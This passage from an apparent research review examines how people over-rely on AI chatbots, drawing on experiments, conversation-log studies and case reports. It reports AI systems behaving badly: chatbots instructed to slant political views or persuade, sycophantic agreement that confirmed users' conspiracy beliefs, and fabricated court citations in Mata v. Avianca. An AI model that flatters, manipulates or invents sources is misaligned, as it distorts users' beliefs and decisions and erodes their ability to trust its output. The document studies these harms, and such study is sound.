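That explanation is plausible, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so they can't show that anything changed. Civil servants may differ from other citizens because of their training, or may have been more careful to avoid appearing prejudiced while the subject was in the news. Repeating the study with officials in a country that had no such scandal, or with Dutch officials after public attention had faded, would help to separate these explanations.

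If the explanation is right, the national setting can change quickly. Araujo and colleagues surveyed their Dutch respondents in 2019, before the scandal brought down the government. A survey that is a few years old may therefore miss what the public has since learned about how algorithms fail.

### Politically slanted chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether partisans resist a chatbot that leans towards the other side. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States to talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now old. They did not mention that the chatbot might be slanted.

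In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics before and after discussing them with the chatbot. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage and which conservatives tend to support. On topics like this, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction, compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot had about 2.2 times the odds of a larger shift in the liberal direction.

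On topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative chatbot moved supporters of both parties in its direction. The liberal chatbot moved neither group further than the neutral one did, possibly because the neutral chatbot had already made people more favourable to these topics.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. The table gives the average change in percentage points for people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

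| Public service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These figures compare each person's budget before and after the conversation. Both groups' changes to education differed clearly from those made with the neutral chatbot, as did Democrats' changes to veterans' services and Republicans' changes to public safety. The other four differences could be due to chance.

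When participants discussed political topics with the chatbot, 80.7% of their first messages asked what the topic was. About 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, compared with 48% in the budget task. A slanted answer can therefore influence someone who thinks they are only looking up a fact, and who may have less reason to seek a second view.

Other evidence suggests that people with firm views are harder to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants talked with chatbots that argued from a political standpoint, and the chatbots changed attitudes overall. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that moderate, open-minded people seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views could become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them.

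This exploratory finding doesn't necessarily contradict Fisher and colleagues' results, because belonging to a party doesn't give someone a firm opinion on covenant marriage. People also have no fixed position on most questions they bring to chatbots, such as how to contest a parking fine, so partisan resistance may offer little protection there.

Neither experiment measured over-reliance, because political opinions and an imaginary city's budget have no correct answer. They measured changes in stated opinions and choices, which are closer to behaviour than survey answers about attitudes to AI, but they don't show whether anyone would have checked the chatbot's claims.

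### Whether knowing about AI protects people

Fisher and colleagues found that people who reported knowing more about AI were slightly less influenced by the slanted chatbots. The correlation is weak, and the researchers asked about knowledge after the tasks, so it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would protect them.

Recognising that the chatbot was biased did not reduce its influence. This may be because people can notice a slant without knowing the facts that the answer leaves out. Someone who has never heard of covenant marriage may suspect that the chatbot favours it but know no arguments against it.

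Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, provide better causal evidence because they randomly assigned some participants to read a short warning before talking to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. The warning explained that chatbots can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or to present information selectively. The two experiments included 3,208 Americans. One experiment used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy, and the other used Grok 4.5 to discuss one of 15 political questions.

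Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). This was a modest absolute reduction of about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue worked no better than the general warning.

The percentage is less certain than it looks. The chatbot argued against each participant's original position unless that position was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, so this tendency may explain some of the apparent persuasion. It doesn't undermine the comparison between people with and without a warning, because it should affect both groups.

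The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. People can evidently become more resistant to a chatbot's arguments without reporting a lower opinion of AI, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the change. But Orchinik and Rand did not record whether anyone looked up a claim, and their chatbots always tried to persuade, so the warning might have made people more careful or just less willing to change their minds. If the latter, it could also lead them to reject correct advice.

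## Conversation records and case reports

Transcripts of real conversations show how people reply to a chatbot when no researcher has set the task or planted an error. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared online from several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to contribute.

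### Accepting, checking and challenging

A language model sorted each user's message into one of four categories. In Biswas and Lin's example, a chatbot tells a user that an official notice gives Friday as the application deadline. If the user replies "Where does it say that?", the message counts as checking. Replying "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging, and carrying on, for instance by asking which documents to send, counts as accepting the answer. The fourth category, which Biswas and Lin left out of their main analysis, covers messages that don't respond to a checkable claim or recommendation.

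That left 368,644 pairs. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them and accepted it in the rest.

One person then reviewed a sample of the messages without seeing the model's labels. The reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but only 81% of the "accepting" ones. If every message wrongly labelled as accepting was really a check or a challenge, the true share of checks and challenges would be about 42% (28.7 + 0.19 × 71.3). No second person repeated the review, so how often two people would agree is unknown.

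Even perfect labels would not measure complacency, because the records don't include clicks on links or visits to other sites. Someone who reads an answer about a tax deadline, confirms it on the tax authority's website and returns with a question about the form would be labelled as accepting the answer. The records also don't show whether the answer was right or how much depended on it.

Biswas and Lin needed a user's reply to classify, so they could not include anyone who read an answer, closed the chat and acted on it. Those people may include some of the most complacent users. Some of the checks they did count were probably weak, such as asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" The true rate of useful checking could therefore be higher or lower than 28.7%.

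### Appeals to authority

About 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because the researchers detected appeals to authority with a list of phrases, and a check of about 20 flagged answers suggested that only two thirds were real appeals. That would reduce the share to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address.

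The public records may also be missing sources that users saw. Of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something specific, 39.8% had no source in the released data, and Biswas and Lin could not tell whether Perplexity had shown users one.

They then compared how users replied to answers with and without particular features, after adjusting for the topic, the model, and the answer's length and position in the conversation. In the table, a value of 1.10 means the ratio of checking replies to accepting replies was 10% higher when the answer had that feature.

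| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Appeal to authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The figures for links come from a version of the analysis that adjusted for the model in less detail. Answers with a link drew more questions, but links don't necessarily make people suspicious. A user who already doubts the chatbot may ask for a source, get a link and keep questioning the answer.

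In these records, users challenged confident answers slightly more often than tentative ones, with no clear difference in checking. The records therefore don't suggest that confident wording discourages people from openly questioning answers. But they are weak evidence against such an effect, because the people who received confident answers may have differed from those who received tentative ones.

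The features of an answer were poor predictors of what the user would do next. Given two replies of different types, a statistical model using only these features would rank them correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation did slightly better, at 59%.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in this top tenth, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. Technical users may question more because they find out quickly when an answer fails, for instance when a program won't run.

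A user who questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next than a user who had accepted one. But most of this difference arose because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. Within a single conversation, the estimates ranged from slightly negative to about eight points, depending on the method. The pattern could reflect a lasting disposition to question answers or a run of bad answers, and it isn't possible to tell from the records which explanation applies to which users.

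### Asking AI for a verdict

Many personal questions have no correct answer to check against, so *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looks at how much of the thinking people ask the AI to do. It defines "oracle use" as treating a chatbot as an authority on a subjective personal question. For each kind of task, it also describes a way of asking that leaves the judgement with the user. The examples below are invented.

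| Task | Oracle role | Example | Alternative role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Is my sister angry with me?" | Contextualizer | "What might explain my sister's silence?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator | "Was I selfish to miss the wedding?" | Deliberator | "How might each side see it?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker | "Should I take the job in Leeds?" | Strategist | "What are my options, and where could each lead?" |
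| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer | "Write to my landlord about the deposit." | Editor | "Make my letter to the landlord firmer." |

The researchers used a language model to assign each message to one of these eight roles or to none. Two of the researchers also labelled 219 messages by hand. Their agreement with each other and with the model was substantial but far from perfect, partly because a single message can fit several roles.

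Asking an oracle question does not necessarily make someone complacent. Someone who asks whether to take the job in Leeds may read the reply, disagree with it and ring a friend. The method captures what people delegate when they ask, an early stage of the process that can end with advice going unchecked.

#### Public conversations

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to almost 69,000 prompts. About 60,000 came from WildChat, one of the collections that Biswas and Lin used, and dated from February 2023 to May 2024. The rest came from ThoughtTrace, a smaller 2026 collection that includes information about the users. Most of the prompts fitted none of the eight roles.

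More than 90% of people's questions about feelings, motives or right and wrong were oracle questions, compared with close to half of their questions about choosing what to do and about writing. The higher figure may partly reflect ordinary speech, since people seldom ask anyone to list possible interpretations of a text message.

In WildChat, requests for interpretation and moral judgement grew as a share of the personal questions, while requests to set out options shrank. The evidence for the two increases is modest, because each had a p-value of about 0.04 and the researchers tested several types of request, so a result like that could easily arise by chance. When they measured each type as a share of all prompts, only the increase in requests for interpretation remained statistically significant.

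These public prompts don't establish a trend up to 2026, because WildChat's data end in May 2024 and ThoughtTrace covers a single period with different users and models. Evidence for the later years comes from chat histories that people donated.

In ThoughtTrace, oracle use was more common among men, people under 34 and those who used AI at least weekly. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference by education. Likewise, graduates and non-graduates in the UK survey described earlier trusted chatbots to a similar extent.

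### What people think they use AI for

For the donated histories, the researchers recruited 52 people in the United States who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Their 140,834 messages ran from December 2022 to August 2026. Participants uploaded their histories to a tool that labelled the messages, and shared only the labels with the researchers.

The proportion of oracle questions rose steadily, and its correlation with time was 0.80. Requests for decisions and for interpretations increased, while requests to set out options fell. The correlation measures how steady the rise was, so a small but regular increase could produce the same figure as a large one.

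The group was also highly selected. Of the 932 people who began the recruitment survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. People who had come to depend on AI may have been more interested in seeing their own records, or more embarrassed to share them.

Before seeing the results, participants had ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role, compared with the six or seven or so expected from guessing among eight roles. Decision-maker was the most common role in the records, but participants' combined ranking put it fourth. They ranked deliberator second, the role in which AI sets out different perspectives on a moral question, though it was second to last in the records.

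Participants mostly erred in their own favour. When they put a role that left the judgement to them among their top three, it was actually one of their three least common roles 40% of the time, compared with 12% for oracle roles.

Participants may have misunderstood some of the categories, and the labelling model certainly made mistakes. But 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise at it. This is another reason to doubt what people say in surveys about how carefully they check.

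Some comments linked reliance to the user's situation. One participant wrote that they tended to let AI decide "when I'm under stress, or facing big decisions in my life", and went back to working things out for themselves when life settled down. Another blamed their reliance on constant self-doubt. The same person may therefore hand over more judgements at some times than at others, which a survey of general attitudes would not show.

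Twenty-five participants thought they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 thought they used it too much and four too little. Nineteen said they intended to rely on it less as an oracle. The researchers measured these intentions immediately after showing participants the report, so they don't know whether anyone's behaviour changed.

### Perceptions of AI and biased replies

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether people ask more of AI than of another person. They had 520 participants discuss a real decision about work or relationships over six to eight turns. Half knew their partner was an AI model. The others believed they were talking to another participant, but their partner was also an AI model, instructed to play a human.

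Oracle questions made up 20.0% of messages to the acknowledged AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. In a seven-message conversation, that is about 1.4 oracle questions compared with 0.8. Most of the difference came from requests for a decision.

This is fairly good evidence that people are more willing to hand a decision to AI than to a person. Some of the difference may be politeness, because deciding someone's future is a lot to ask of a stranger. The AI models may also have replied differently when pretending to be human, and so prompted different questions.

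Before the conversation, participants in the AI group described AI with a metaphor. Those whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of sending at least one oracle question. The researchers did not assign people's views of AI, so something that goes with warmth, such as frequent use, may explain the difference.

To examine the system's features, Cheng and colleagues analysed messages from an existing three-week study of 1,015 people. The study had randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a challenging one that contradicted them, or a balanced one.

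| Chatbot | Messages that were oracle questions |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5.4% |
| Challenging | 5.5% |
| Balanced | 4.4% |

Both biased chatbots, the sycophantic one and the one that challenged people, increased oracle use by about one message in a hundred, so flattery alone can't explain the increase. Perhaps people ask for more verdicts once a chatbot has shown that it will take a side. Users of the sycophantic chatbot increasingly asked for interpretations of themselves and others, while users of the challenging one increasingly asked whether something was right or wrong.

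Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about system features than the associations in Biswas and Lin's records. The result shows that how a chatbot replies can change what people later ask it. The laboratory experiments on sycophancy described earlier instead measured the effect on how right people felt after a single exchange. Because replies seem to matter, Cheng and colleagues went on to test answers redesigned to support the user's own judgement.

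### Conversations that may leave users worse off

A larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those in which handing over judgement could do harm. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the company's records provided a far larger sample than volunteers could have.

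Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. A transcript rarely contains enough to establish this, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI that confirms a user's delusions could distort the user's view of reality. When users regularly let an AI decide who is in the right, or what to say to a partner, it could distort their value judgements or actions.

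Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so an average across all uses makes personal advice look safer than it is.

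Another Claude model did the rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but it could still have confused many mild cases with moderate ones, so the 8% figure is approximate.

#### How users and the system reinforce each other

When Claude may have distorted users' beliefs, it more often did so by endorsing what they already suspected than by inventing facts. In the most troubling examples, users described everyday events as signs of a conspiracy against them, Claude emphatically agreed, and they returned with larger claims. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion, most users built on what Claude had confirmed, and few checked it against anything else.

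A chatbot that agrees readily is more dangerous for a user who wants a suspicion confirmed, which resembles an interaction effect. But transcripts can't establish one as an experiment could. The researchers did not vary how agreeable Claude was, and users who sought confirmation may have received more of it because they kept asking.

About one conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The potential for disempowerment was greater when users were more vulnerable, more dependent on the AI or more attached to it, or when they treated it as a higher authority. However, the same model rated both the user's state and the potential for disempowerment from the same transcript, so one rating may have influenced the other.

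Among conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence, about a quarter involved users whose human support had collapsed. Most users had some support but felt that it left gaps. The study adds some evidence on access to human help, which none of the experiments on users and systems varied. But it lacks data on income, education and most other details of people's lives, because each transcript is not linked to any other record.

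#### Regret and approval

Sometimes users reported what happened next. In the sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted false beliefs or acted on them in about 720 (0.048%), and that people had acted against their own values in about 270 (0.018%). The real numbers are probably higher, since someone who regrets following advice has little reason to return and tell the chatbot.

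Many of the regretful users had sent messages that Claude wrote or helped them write, often to a partner, a former partner or a relative. Some later felt that the words were not their own, and several had damaged the relationship. The messages may have contained no factual errors, but the users had not checked whether they expressed what they wanted to say, which required only rereading and thinking.

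Most people who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, so neither regret nor dissatisfaction would have alerted them to the problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. This was also true when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted someone else's moral judgement.

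Potential disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Changes in subject matter don't fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. But the people who chose to leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The increase is consistent with the growth in oracle use among the 52 donors, although neither the raters nor the donors represent chatbot users as a whole.

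### Bromide in place of salt

Medical case reports trace a harm back to its causes, while conversation records usually stop before the user acts. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

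The man had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, was bad for him. He found advice only on eating less sodium, so he decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

His beliefs played a part. He already wanted to eliminate chloride when he first consulted the chatbot, and he believed bromide was a suitable replacement. His college study of nutrition inspired the experiment and may have made him more confident in it, though a little knowledge of a subject may not be enough to reveal the flaw in a plan.

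His circumstances made the plan easy to carry out. He could order the compound online without dealing with anyone who might have asked what it was for. He also followed an extremely restrictive diet and distilled his own water, so replacing his salt may not have seemed drastic to him.

The system's role is harder to establish because the doctors did not have the man's conversation. They think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now old. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The doctors suspect that the man had read about a substitution meant for some other purpose, such as cleaning.

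If they are right, the chatbot may have given a reasonable answer to a question about chemistry, and the man applied it to food. Without the transcript, nobody can tell whether the reply also contained a warning. If it did, he ignored evidence in front of him, which would be closer to strong automation bias; if not, he failed to look for evidence elsewhere, which is the weak form.

Either way, the cost-benefit formula suggests that he should have checked. Suppose he saw only a 1% chance that bromide was unsafe, a search had a 90% chance of revealing the danger, and he valued avoiding a serious poisoning at £10,000. Checking would then have been worth £90 to him (0.01 × 0.9 × £10,000), far more than a few minutes of his time.

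OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT included a general warning not to rely on the output as a sole source, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. But a user could easily agree to those terms long before asking about salt.

### How cases come to light

A published case can show that a certain kind of harm is possible, but not how common it is. If a million people asked a chatbot how to replace an ingredient, doctors might publish one poisoning case whether 20 or 20,000 of them had been harmed. People who asked the same question, received a warning and avoided harm would not appear in case reports.

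Doctors and journalists also choose cases partly because AI makes them interesting. Psychiatric Times (2025) said the AI angle "stole the stage" in the bromide case, although the patient's hallucinations were arguably more relevant to psychiatrists. He might have found bromide through an ordinary web search, and the case would then have attracted much less attention.

Cause and effect can be even harder to separate when the harm is psychological. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a case of new-onset psychosis in connection with chatbot use. They warn that it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or a worsening of existing problems. A user who was already ill may have been less able to check the chatbot's answers even before it said anything misleading, and calling that complacency would blame them for a symptom.

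#### Invented court decisions

Legal cases offer firmer evidence about the error itself, because anyone can check whether a court decision exists. In June 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting fictitious court decisions that an AI system had generated. Biswas and Lin cite the case as an example of what can happen when people rely on apparent authority.

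The relevant system feature here is that it can invent legal cases that look real. A named case goes further than the vague references to research that Biswas and Lin counted, because it encourages the reader to assume that someone has already found the case. The name also makes checking easier, since a lawyer can search for it.

The lawyers' circumstances differed greatly from those of the man who ate bromide. They had professional training, and the court could punish them for a false filing. That accountability evidently did not ensure that they verified the citations. The sanction alone doesn't show what they believed about the AI, or whether they missed the error because of misplaced trust or haste.

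Opposing lawyers and judges have good reason to look up the cases in a filing, so invented citations are more likely to be discovered than most bad advice. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's mistaken pension advice may never learn of the mistake, let alone appear in a court record. The number of known legal cases is therefore a poor guide to where unchecked advice does the most harm.

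## Trials of ways to make people check

Researchers run randomised trials of remedies such as warnings because conversation records and case reports can show that someone failed to check an AI's advice, but not what would have made them check it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies into two kinds. Some encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves, for example by making them think before they accept an answer. Others help users understand how reliable the system is, through explanations or statements of certainty. Neither kind changes the user's circumstances, such as the price of a doctor's appointment.

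### How caution can cause mistakes

A remedy that makes people more cautious usually leads them to reject some right advice as well as some wrong advice. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 two-choice questions, and users follow 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. A warning cuts this to 80%, so users reject another 100 answers. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, 20 of those answers were wrong and 80 were right, so the warning prevents 20 mistakes and causes 80.

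| Chatbot's accuracy | Mistakes prevented | Mistakes caused | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 40 | 20 fewer |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | None |
| 80% | 20 | 80 | 60 more |
| 95% | 5 | 95 | 90 more |

The warning may still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. If the advice is right 80% of the time, following wrong advice would have to do more than four times as much harm (80 ÷ 20), and at 95% more than 19 times. Someone with chest pain who follows wrong advice to wait may die, while someone who rejects correct advice to wait may only make a needless trip to hospital. When the question is which phone contract is cheaper, the two mistakes do about the same harm.

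A warning works better if it makes people selective about which advice they follow. An AI that is 80% accurate gives four right answers for every wrong one, so a warning reduces mistakes overall if it lowers how often people follow wrong advice by more than four times as many percentage points as it lowers how often they follow right advice. A warning also works better if people respond by checking the answer instead of rejecting it, because a good check lets them keep the right answers.

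Real users are often not very selective about which AI advice they reject. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%, so they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 ÷ 25) and 28% of the right advice (20.8 ÷ 75). Varying how finely the AI broke down its advice and whether it gave explanations changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

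A trial that reports only a fall in over-reliance can make a harmful remedy look successful. The same problem arises when a task has no right answers. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), presenting an AI as having values of its own made people rely on it less when writing. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the AI's suggestions were.

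### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a total of 616 people. To diagnose a fictional disease from images of tissue, participants only had to judge whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled the first 60 images positive or negative and was always wrong about the ten images with one mixture of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

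In the first experiment, the researchers told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. A third group heard nothing about the AI's accuracy. The second and third experiments replaced the figures with a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also included a group that never had the AI's help.

| Experiment and message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of image after the AI was switched off |
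|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no message | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: no AI at all | 4% | 6% |

The same warning worked in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third to how often people followed wrong advice. Warned participants in the third experiment still made about eight times as many errors on the images the AI got wrong as people who worked without AI.

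Vicente and Matute's first experiment gives limited support for their conclusion that stating the error rate is better than stating the accuracy. Students who heard "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than students who heard nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could have been due to chance.

They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's mistake once they were working alone. Unwarned participants made significantly more errors than the group without AI, while warned participants did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not statistically significant either.

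In the first experiment, students who heard the warning "20% wrong" made about 1.6 fewer errors each on the ten images where the AI was wrong than students who heard nothing. On the 50 images where it was right, the two groups did about equally well. However, anyone could see the right answer by looking at the image, so a suspicious participant had little reason to reject a correct label. People can't check a chatbot's pension advice just by looking at it, so a warning might lead them to reject good advice too.

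Students who had heard nothing followed more of the AI's wrong advice than the two informed groups, yet they estimated its error rate more accurately. Afterwards they guessed that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, while the informed groups guessed 27% and 35%. The true figure was 17%. Ignorance of the error rate therefore doesn't explain why people followed the AI. This conflicts with a simple overtrust account, which predicts that people who know the error rate will check enough. The students may not have known which recommendations to doubt, or may have worked out the error rate too late for it to help.

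In all three of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants who trusted AI in healthcare more made more errors on the images the AI got wrong, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.42. The researchers measured trust only afterwards, so making the errors could have raised trust rather than the reverse. They did not test whether the warnings helped some people more than others.

### Warnings about health advice

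Chatbots commonly display a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this disclaimer with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. A baseline group of 116 saw only the disclaimer, at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, showed a poor reply to a health question and explained what was wrong with it.

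The researchers varied the cards in two ways. Some cards listed general AI risks and others listed risks specific to health, although all the examples were about health. Some participants also read cards explaining why the risks arise, for instance because a language model generates text by probability. Everyone then read the same five conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions about trust and confidence.

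The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general ones. Explaining the causes of the risks may have lowered it a little more, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Zhou and colleagues also expected the cards to make participants more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot for health information. But participants' average confidence rating was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

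The cards' effects varied between people. Participants had first answered two test questions about AI. In the baseline group, those who scored lowest trusted chatbots most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust most among people with low scores, bringing their trust closer to that of the others. The cards raised confidence only among people with higher AI literacy, and lowered it among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

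These differences come from exploratory tests. Zhou and colleagues report ten in their results but mention 15 in their methods. With that many tests, one or two could easily look significant by chance. The link between AI literacy and the effect on confidence is the best supported (p = 0.001) and would remain significant after a strict correction for 15 tests, unlike the links with trust (p = 0.033) and effortful thinking (p = 0.019).

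A fall in confidence may help if people who know little about AI are too sure of their ability to judge when to use it, since some doubt may lead them to ask someone else. It could equally make them give up on useful advice. Participants' written comments suggest that many did not know what to do with the warning. They often wrote that people should verify important information, but rarely said what they would verify or how.

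The cards' effect also depended on what people used chatbots for. The cards made people less comfortable using chatbots, relative to ordinary web search, for medical questions and for managing a disability or long-term condition. They made no clear difference for companionship, for which people preferred chatbots to search with or without the cards.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone followed wrong advice, rejected right advice or checked a reply. Lower trust may not change behaviour, and Orchinik and Rand's warning made people harder to persuade without significantly lowering their trust in AI. Participants in the health study also answered immediately after reading about AI's failures, so the effect could fade after a few weeks of apparently good answers.

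### More checking without better decisions

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, recorded what people checked. Despite the title, their experiment tested written instructions and ways of displaying data, not a checklist. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters choosing five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' details.

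One group was told in writing that similar systems make errors and to check all relevant information. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with eight in a control group. For the second, it spent 32 seconds on the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the control group. Only four of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly between the groups, so the evidence that these instructions increased checking is modest.

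The extra checking did not clearly improve the warned group's choices. Out of five suitable applicants, the warned group found 4.39 on average for the first job and 4.39 for the second, compared with 4.10 and 4.46 in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant. The control group already did well, which left little room for improvement. Across all participants, people who opened more of the details chose better, so checking may have helped even though the warning didn't prompt enough of it. Alternatively, more conscientious people may have both checked more and chosen better.

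The warned group rated their own decisions 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the control group. Their actual results were no better, so the warning may have given them unearned confidence. The results don't include separate figures for how often people followed the dashboard's right and wrong ratings.

Kupfer and colleagues also showed half the participants one overall score for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single score spent less time on the opening screen, but they checked the details about as much as the others and chose equally well.

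### Lessons in AI literacy

A lesson can do more than a warning by teaching people when an AI is likely to fail. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that lessons should correct common misconceptions, for instance by showing that a chatbot's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also point out that technical test scores mean little to most people. A user told that a model scored 85% on a standard benchmark doesn't learn how often it is wrong about tax. A plain summary of what the model does well and badly would be more useful.

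Lessons have had mixed results in trials. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. But it also cites a 2025 study titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied conversations in which people ranked items with a chatbot's help. When a user's errors carried over into the chatbot's replies, both the advice and the user's final answers got worse. Training users in AI literacy and prompt writing made the chatbot less likely to copy a wrong ranking directly, but errors still spread into its replies. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training may not be enough and that the systems need to change.

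People may learn more from experiencing errors than from being told about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on simulated process control in which people who saw the system fail during training relied on it less later. They suggest that employers program occasional errors into recruitment software and point them out when staff miss them. This would be dangerous in a chatbot that gives real medical advice, because a user might act on a planted error before seeing the correction. A practice session could use the same method safely.

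### Thinking before accepting the advice

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. An AI adviser might withhold its answer until the user has given their own, delay the answer, or ask the user why the answer could be wrong.

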